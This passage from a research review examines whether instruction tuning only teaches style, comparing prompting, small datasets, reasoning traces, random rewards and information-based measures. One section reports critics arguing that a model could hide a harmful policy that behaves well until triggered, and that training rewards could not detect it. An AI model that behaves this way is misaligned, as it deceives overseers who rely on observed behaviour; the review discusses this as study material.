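If tuning mostly selects a style, a prompt might select it too. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example requests with responses. It is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. The example responses begin by engaging with the question, often continue with a numbered list and end with a summary. One declines to explain how to torture a friend who stole money and offers other advice.

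GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Plain examples without the assistant's style helped much less, raising Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. With URIAL, the model's grade for factual accuracy rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt contained no facts about most of the test subjects. The base model presumably contained more knowledge than its ordinary responses showed, unless the style of the answers also raised their accuracy grades.

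This result is stronger evidence than LIMA's that the ability was already in the base model, because a prompt doesn't change any parameters. But it doesn't show that tuning is unnecessary, and Lin and colleagues still recommended tuning for coding, maths and models that act as agents.

### Harder tests of URIAL

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

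| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched tuning on Llama-2-70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had used, but fell well short of it on the newer Llamas and GPT-4. The tuned versions had gone through their developers' full post-training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone. URIAL's follow-up scores were low partly because each of its three examples is a single exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

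Some of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings used by Lin and colleagues, who always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. Sampling more randomly hurt the base model badly but hardly affected the tuned one. Tuning had therefore made good tokens more probable. A comparison of ranks can miss this, because a token can be the first choice in both models but have a probability of 0.3 in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned one.

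Zhao and colleagues then changed how the questions and answers in the prompt fitted together. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer scores with URIAL's three examples and three more that they had selected:

| Content of the prompt | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No examples | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.98 |
| Each question with its own answer | 7.81 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 2.13 |

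Answers alone helped, as they did in response tuning, but correct question-answer pairs helped more. Mismatched pairs severely hurt performance, probably because the model copied the pattern and answered the wrong question. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification, but on open-ended requests the base model clearly used the relation between question and answer.

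### Sounding like ChatGPT

An assistant's style can also hide a lack of ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, using up to 150 million tokens, about 200 times as many as LIMA. Crowd workers rated around 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

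The tuned model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the tuned model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before tuning. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. But when asked about a reinforcement learning method, the tuned model wrote a confident, well-organised explanation that was completely wrong. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, these broadly tuned models did no better than the base models, and sometimes did worse.

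The clearest comparison uses Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Broad tuning didn't raise scores, which supports the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. But the drop doesn't prove that the models forgot facts, because the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer can fail it. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests.

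Tuning on factual questions closed about 60% of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT. The models may have learned new facts, or they may have become better at giving the short answers that score well on the test. Either way, the results show that high ratings from crowd workers can't establish that a tuned model has a stronger model's knowledge.

A later paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, raises the same doubt about language models used as judges. It reports that their preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

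### Is a preferred answer an aligned one?

Critics on the AI safety forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum raised a broader objection to LIMA's evidence. The post *MetaAI* argues that people's preferences on 300 prompts are a poor measure of an assistant, and that the researchers should have run standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. It adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to make models safe and consistent. An assistant that gives slightly better answers but abuses one user in ten is worse overall, yet it could still win most comparisons.

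LIMA's safety results were mixed. Its training data included 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When someone asked how to drug a neighbour's dog without anyone noticing, it recommended a medicine. Zhou and colleagues reported this analysis only for LIMA, so the 80% can't be compared with results for other models.

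One reply on the Alignment Forum pointed out that several of the suggested tests measure capabilities, which alignment training probably wouldn't improve. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts the same, so these tests could have checked its claim about capabilities even if they didn't measure safety. Another commenter defended human ratings because a model may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, and noted that GPT-4 was a strong model to compare against.

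The critic also argued against the hypothesis on theoretical grounds: a few examples of good behaviour are consistent with both a helpful character and a harmful one that behaves well until something triggers it. In the discussion under *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a reader objected that eliminating harmful responses was never part of the hypothesis. The critic replied that the criticism was aimed at the corollary, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues hadn't defined what it means to tune a model "sufficiently", so LIMA may meet the standard if 80% safe responses are enough.

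The argument about hidden characters shows that good examples can't rule out a harmful policy, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, though the critic thought it might escape it because it no longer trains a model purely to predict text. It can only reward or penalise behaviour that occurs in training, so a policy that waits for a rare trigger could still get high rewards.

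### Small chat datasets and newer models

Research on small training sets has since turned mostly to reasoning, but a few results from 2025 and 2026 concern chat. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with tuning on the same examples, using 3 to 4,000 examples from a high-quality dataset called SkillMix. For Mistral-7B, the two methods produced first answers of almost equal quality with up to 50 examples. With more examples, tuning kept improving while prompting levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B did better when prompted with 3 to 30 examples than when tuned on the same number, and tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompts.

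Tuning generalised better than prompting to follow-up questions on both models, even though all the training examples were single exchanges. Adding more single exchanges to the prompt made follow-up answers worse than the base model's. A model apparently copies the layout of examples in its prompt more rigidly than the layout of examples it was trained on.

Example quality mattered more than one might infer from the small size of Zhou and colleagues' dataset. Examples from another collection, Evol-Instruct, gave clearly worse results than those from SkillMix at every size, for both prompting and tuning. An and colleagues' raters rejected fewer responses after tuning on Alpaca than after tuning on LIMA's examples. This could reflect the quality of Alpaca's responses, their much larger number, or both.

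Following precise instructions also seems to require little information compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that the base models it tested reached their best scores on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, with about 1.25 megabytes of added information, whereas pretraining had used terabytes. But 1.25 megabytes is hundreds of times the size of the URIAL prompt, and enough to hold many specific habits as well as a general rule for doing what users ask.

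## Does tuning improve correctness as well as style?

Problems with checkable answers can show whether tuning improves a model's accuracy or only its style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used such problems in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* to test whether tuning stops helping after a small number of examples, as LIMA's results seemed to suggest.

They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on one kind of task at a time: grade-school maths (GSM8K), "multihop" questions that require two facts in sequence, coding, or instructions that a program can check (IFEval). The training sets ranged from 100 examples to as many as the data allowed, which could be 10,000 or more. The test prompts contained no worked examples.

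### Scores that keep rising

The scores followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B on maths, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplied the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The fitted curves for that model give these scores:

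| Task | Score with 100 examples | Score with the full training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 36 | 62 (7,500 examples) |
| Multihop questions | 21 | 32 (2,700) |
| Coding | 33 | 40 (10,000) |
| Instructions, tuned on Conifer | 46 | 64 (5,000) |
| Instructions, tuned on Dolly | 38 | 49 (15,000) |

For maths at least, a hundred examples were clearly not enough. The formula only describes the tested range, since it gives an untuned model a score of zero and passes 100% at about 280,000 examples. The fit for multihop questions is also loose, perhaps because that test had only 100 questions. The curve predicts 28% at 1,000 examples, but the model scored 36% with that many examples in another comparison.

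The curves were probably steeper because the training and test tasks matched closely. The maths and multihop data each came from a single dataset, split into training and test questions, and these tasks had the steepest curves for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For instruction following, 5,000 examples from Conifer helped more than 15,000 from Dolly. Conifer's requests contain many explicit constraints, like those in the test, while Dolly's are mostly ordinary questions such as how to start running.

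A model can gain from such a match by learning patterns in the dataset, such as how many steps its solutions usually take. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the maths models on GSM1k, a newer set of problems, and found a similar trend, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the test answers. But GSM1k is modelled on GSM8K, so the result doesn't show that the models improved at other kinds of maths.

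### A judge that prefers the wrong answers

One experiment compared Llama-3-8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o judged which response was better, using the LIMA team's evaluation prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
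| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths questions, the judge almost always preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the maths-tuned one, even though the LIMA-tuned model was usually wrong. The maths-tuned model had learned GSM8K's terse format, in which short questions and answers are separated by asterisks and followed by four hash signs and a number. The LIMA-tuned model presumably wrote ordinary explanations, which look more helpful. On multihop questions, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

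The 14.7% score may also understate the LIMA-tuned model's maths ability, because the model was not trained to put its answer where a grading program might look for it.

### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in maths, arithmetic errors. Tuning on 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, while the reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

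They also report correlations for the 8B model. An r² of 1 would mean that changes in one count are exactly proportional to changes in the other.

| Correlation with total mistakes | Maths | Multihop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning errors | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Formatting errors | 0.93 | 0.83 |

These figures do little to distinguish between the two explanations, especially for maths. Each is based on four points, and any two counts that both fall during training will correlate strongly. Most wrong maths answers contain a reasoning error, so the number of reasoning errors has to follow the total. GPT-4o's instructions for finding reasoning errors in maths also stated that the response was incorrect, which may have made it more likely to find one.

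The score itself is better evidence that tuning improves correctness. Few formatting errors remained after 100 examples, yet the fitted maths score then rose from 36% to 62%, so learning the hash-sign format can't explain that rise.

Some of the improvement might come from a subtler kind of format. The training solutions break each problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn. A model might need thousands of examples to do this well, and it would then solve more problems using arithmetic it could already do. Whether that counts as style or ability is partly a matter of definition, so later work measures how much information a model needs to reach a given score. The base models had no worked examples to imitate, so it would also help to know how well they could do with the best possible prompt.

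### Facts from after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and the other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They gave models the events either as training data or in the prompt.

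| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no new facts | 8% | 12% |
| Tuned on multihop questions, no new facts | 32% | 27% |
| Base model, trained on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Tuned on multihop questions, then trained on the events | 81% | 55% |
| Base model, event in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned on multihop questions, event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

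Training on the events added knowledge. The scores on direct questions overstate how much, because the models were trained on those same questions, but the models could also use some of the new facts to answer two-step questions. The superficial alignment hypothesis allows tuning to add a little knowledge, so a hundred added facts don't refute it.

The base model got only 49% of the direct questions right when the answer was already in its prompt. Many of its failures must therefore have come from how it responded rather than from missing knowledge. Tuning it first on LIMA's examples raised its two-step score with the event in the prompt from 34% to 48%. Tuning on multihop questions raised that score to 71%, so practice at the task helped well beyond what general assistant training provided.

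### When style makes answers less accurate

Chat data produced less encouraging results. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2 and other base models on datasets including Alpaca, LIMA and a 326,000-example mixture. They used both full tuning, which can change all of a model's parameters, and LoRA, which leaves those parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They then measured how far each tuned model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using a divergence that is zero when the two are identical.

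| Llama-2-7B | Divergence in the first 5% of each sentence | Divergence in the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Full tuning | 1.08 | 0.59 |

Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning mostly changed how sentences began. They conclude that it teaches a model to start a response, and that the content then comes from the base model's knowledge. Training on up to 326 times as much data did not significantly change the grades GPT-4 gave the responses for helpfulness, accuracy and three other qualities.

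Full tuning changed more and made answers less accurate. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned Llama model answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The first is a nickname of Spokane, Washington, which appeared in the tuning data alongside the world's largest basketball tournament. A LoRA-tuned model answered with the 45-letter name of a lung disease and "a". About 72% of the phrases that expert readers marked as false or unhelpful appeared in the tuning data. Some common phrases would appear there by chance, but the readers also found that the models tended to borrow from examples about similar concepts.

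An assistant's style can cause errors. LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and a model that imitates them may invent details when it lacks knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the responses, tuned another model on the short versions, and asked four experts to compare the two models. In about half of the comparisons, only the model trained on long responses made something up.

They limit their conclusions to single exchanges with chat models and warn against applying them to fine-tuning in general. Their results are therefore compatible with the rising maths scores. Training on 7,500 maths problems gives a model far more practice at one skill than training on Alpaca or LIMA does.

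### A thousand worked solutions

Small training sets have also worked well with reasoning traces, the long working that some models write out before giving a final answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, tuned a model on 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, a competition exam for strong US high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems. Earlier models, tuned on about a hundred times as many examples, had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

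In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The tuned model scored 50% on AIME 2024. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they added "Wait" to make it continue, which raised the score to 57% without further training.

A small set of examples can still contain a lot of information. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only problems on which much stronger models often failed. They also credit pretraining. By their account, Llama 3 was pretrained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, while Llama 2 was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total. They hypothesize that a few examples are enough when a model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining,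 so the same 817 problems should help a model without that knowledge much less.

### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

If tuning mostly brings out existing ability, the traces might not have to be correct. Two teams tested this by damaging the traces. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from another reasoning model. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on ten worked solutions for each test. The table gives average scores on each team's own set of maths tests.

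| Training data | 32B model, already instruction-tuned | 7B base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| Intact solutions | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Shuffled steps | 56.1 | 52.4 |
| Mismatched steps or solutions | 44.5 | 46.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. Training on traces with 70% of the digits replaced by random ones still gave a score of 62.0, although replacing all of them gave 2.7. But training on intact traces raised the score by only 9.6 points. Traces with wrong answers lost a third of that gain, and those with 70% random digits lost almost half. These losses are uncertain, because three questions on the 30-question AIME account for most of the difference between training on correct and wrong answers.

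"Structure" here includes the logical connection between steps as well as the layout. A shuffled trace has the same vocabulary, length and tone as an intact one, but its steps no longer follow from each other. The model trained on shuffled traces learned the style but lost the whole gain in accuracy. It began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

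Shuffling did less harm to the 7B base model, which kept more than half of its gain, probably because it had more to learn about giving an answer at all. Yang's team call the step-by-step procedure a format and conclude that most of the improvement comes from imitating it. But only a third of the gain remained with mismatched solutions, which also have that format.

Training on final answers alone cut the 7B model's average to 8.3. The step-by-step format therefore affects correctness directly, because a model that writes out its working can use each result in the next step. A model could learn this format from ten examples and get many more problems right without learning any new mathematics.

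### Solving one maze with the trace of another

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a task on which completely irrelevant traces helped. Each problem was a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and the model had to write a path from the start to the goal. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and gives each one a score:

f = g + h

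Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h estimates the distance left by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A* repeatedly takes the square with the lowest f, adds its open neighbours to the list, and stops when it reaches the goal. The team recorded each step as a line with the square's coordinates and its two costs, so that they could use a program to check whether a trace was a valid search of the maze.

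Models of about 380 million parameters were trained from scratch, so none of their ability could come from pretraining. One was trained on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths. Another was also given the correct A* search trace before each path. A third was trained on the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from a different maze.

| Training data | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, mazes with long corridors | Correct paths, caves |
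| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces did at least as well as the one trained on correct traces on two of the three types, and almost as well on the third. None of the traces it wrote were valid. It wrote a search of some other maze, often running through walls, and then gave a correct path through the maze it was asked about. Reinforcement learning on new mazes raised its score to 99.5%, though all its traces were still invalid. The model trained on correct traces reached 89.6%.

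The traces must therefore have helped for some reason other than describing the right search. Producing extra tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, which might be enough. The swapped traces also contained general information about mazes, such as which squares are next to each other. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that such tokens may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

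Pretraining changed the result. In a further experiment, they tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes, with the traces in ordinary English:

| Training data | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, mazes with long corridors | Correct paths, caves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

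The team describes these results as largely consistent with the first experiment, but swapped traces were now no better than no traces, and much worse on caves. Correct traces gave a clear advantage on the mazes with long corridors. For this model, the results support only the weaker finding that irrelevant traces did little harm on familiar mazes, not that they helped.

### Rewards by coin toss

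Reinforcement learning allows a stricter test, because researchers can remove all information about correctness from the reward. Normally the model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with others when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

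| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 points |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

The false rewards usually had little effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. They changed even the Qwen model's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data.

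In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.1 can move between 0.08 and 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise all the way to 1 because its upper limit is 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in that token's probability but no increases, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

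In this model, one likely behaviour was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% in training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If those two rates had stayed the same, even using code every time would have raised the score to only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

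The starting score may also have been too low. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same team, a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. They argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat simple prompting.

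Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping.

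Newer evidence shows the effect in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem came before the tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens alone had a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. The instruction also asked for the answer after four hash signs, so part of the gain may have come from learning to put it there.

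### Whether tuning extends ability

A base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts already has some ability to solve it, and tuning may only make success more frequent. Li and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 128 answers per problem from untuned models and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct. On a set of olympiad problems, tuned models solved about as many problems with one answer as the same models had solved with 2 to 16 answers before tuning. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and tuning barely improved it. Yang and colleagues likewise found that weaker base models did not benefit from their ten examples.

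The maze results are harder to explain as selection. Qwen3-8B-Base almost never found a path before tuning, but almost always did after training on 50,000 examples that contained only paths, without traces. Valmeekam and colleagues note that its pretraining may have included mazes, in which case it only had to learn the answer format. But the tuned model solved just 0.2% of another type of maze, with randomly placed walls. If tuning had unlocked a general ability to find paths, that ability should have carried over better, so the model seems to have learned a narrower skill.

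How far a skill transfers also depends on how long training lasts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that supervised training on long traces can first lower performance in other subjects, then raise it above the starting level. A short experiment could therefore show only imitation even if longer training would produce a more general improvement. The outcome also varied with data quality and the base model's ability.

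Supervised training may still miss something that reinforcement learning provides. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared models with human data on six kinds of reasoning task. It reports that models trained by reinforcement learning resembled people, but that this resemblance disappeared in models trained to imitate their traces. High scores after supervised tuning also do not reliably predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that such scores can favour simple or uniform training data, and that models with better scores sometimes ended up substantially worse after reinforcement learning.

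## How can the superficial alignment hypothesis be made measurable?

Two papers replace the vague word "superficial" with something measurable: where in the model a change happens, and how much information the change takes.

### Changing only the output layer

A language model chooses each token in two stages. Most of its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and an output layer then converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

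scores = W × h

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by changing only the weight matrix W. The earlier layers, where tokens affect one another, stay as they were in the base model. Given the same text, they therefore compute the same h as before, and only the model's choice of the next token can change.

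To measure this, they gave a base model and its tuned version the same text, and trained a correction to the base model's output layer, W, to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. Training on correct answers could have added knowledge that the tuned model lacked, so they copied the tuned model instead. The table shows the share of the tuned model's improvement that the base model gained from the corrected output layer, calculated from the models' scores.

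| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Avoiding harmful answers (AdvBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen-3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

On a fourth test, which measures toxic language, the new output layer recovered the whole improvement in every model. The averages that Chen and colleagues highlight, 58% for maths and 78% for truthfulness, cover only the Llama-2 models, and the share for maths was much lower in the other two models. The truthfulness and safety tests had only 100 questions each, so their percentages are rough.

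AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 100% figures therefore show that a new output layer is enough to make a model refuse, but not that the model still helps with harmless requests that sound similar. Learning an assistant's style doesn't by itself make a model safe. When Chen and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's examples, the share of its AdvBench responses with the worst harmfulness grade rose from 66% to 84%.

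With a new output layer, the base model used the right method on one maths problem but made an arithmetic error. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The original base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The tuned model got the sum right. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is largely superficial for safety, but that reasoning and the use of context depend on deeper changes.

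However, a "superficial" gain in maths isn't merely cosmetic. Once the new output layer began the response with "To find", the unchanged layers computed products that they hadn't computed before.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the size of a change, regardless of where it happens. Suppose two people have copies of the same model, and one has found a way to make it score 70% on a maths test. The size of the change is the length of the shortest message that would let the other person get the same score.

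They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. The complexity of the task at score δ, given a model's weights θ, is then:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P_θ is a program P that can use the weights, and len(P) is its length in bits, not counting the weights. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least δ on the task.

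A model θ is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task T if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits can reach the score δ using the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many useful tasks with a small b and a high δ, even though reaching that score without the model would take a long program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how small b or how high δ must be, because they see no principled way to choose. Instead, they plot the best score found at each length.

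### How a prompt or a training set becomes a program

The programs are Python scripts, each with a file of extra material. Python and its libraries don't count towards the length.

| Method | Length of the script | Extra material | Length of the extra material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 3,704 bits | Compressed instructions or examples | −log₂ of the probability the model gives the text |
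| Training on some examples | 2,832 bits | Compressed training examples | The same sum, using the model as trained so far |
| Adapter | 8,376 bits | Trained parameters | 16 bits per parameter |

The model compresses the prompt, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The script decompresses the prompt and puts it before each test question.

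For a training set, the script decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. Later batches take fewer bits to encode if the model has learned to predict them. At the end, the script has rebuilt the tuned model from the original weights and the data.

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, as in LoRA. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the smallest LoRA adapter has 8,192 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, or about 16 kilobytes, and a model has many such matrices. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a version that learns how many parameters to keep and how precisely to store them.

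The measure counts only the finished program and excludes the work of finding it. A team could train an adapter on 395,000 maths problems and count only the adapter.

### Why every estimate is an upper bound

C(T_δ | θ) is a minimum over all possible programs, and no procedure can compute it for every task, so researchers can only look for short programs that work. If they find one of 5,000 bits, the true complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but someone may later find one of 500. Finding a short program is therefore good evidence that a task takes little added information, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the task takes a lot.

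Some of the published bounds are probably very loose. The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), the size of a complete copy of its weights. The compressed training set was only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. In principle, a program less than a thousandth as long could contain that data and rebuild the same weights by repeating the training.

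A better search can also lower a bound. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, that control changes throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that supervised training forces a model to learn irrelevant details of each written solution, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

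This model was already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't give a bound for a base model. Part of the gain may also come from format, since the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training in another of the paper's comparisons. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that, in models that had only been pretrained, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap to full tuning.

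Program length also counts material that teaches a model nothing. A long list of random labels takes many bits to store, even though no model can learn from it to predict new labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that leaves this out:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

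Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 1.2 bits when it first sees each example, and 1 bit on new examples after training. The excess description length is the difference, 0.2 bits, times 1,000 examples, or 200 bits. For random labels it is about zero, because the loss on new examples never falls. Learning the answer format can also cause a burst of apparent learning early in training, so it is better to measure only the tokens of the answer itself.

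### Large gains from small programs

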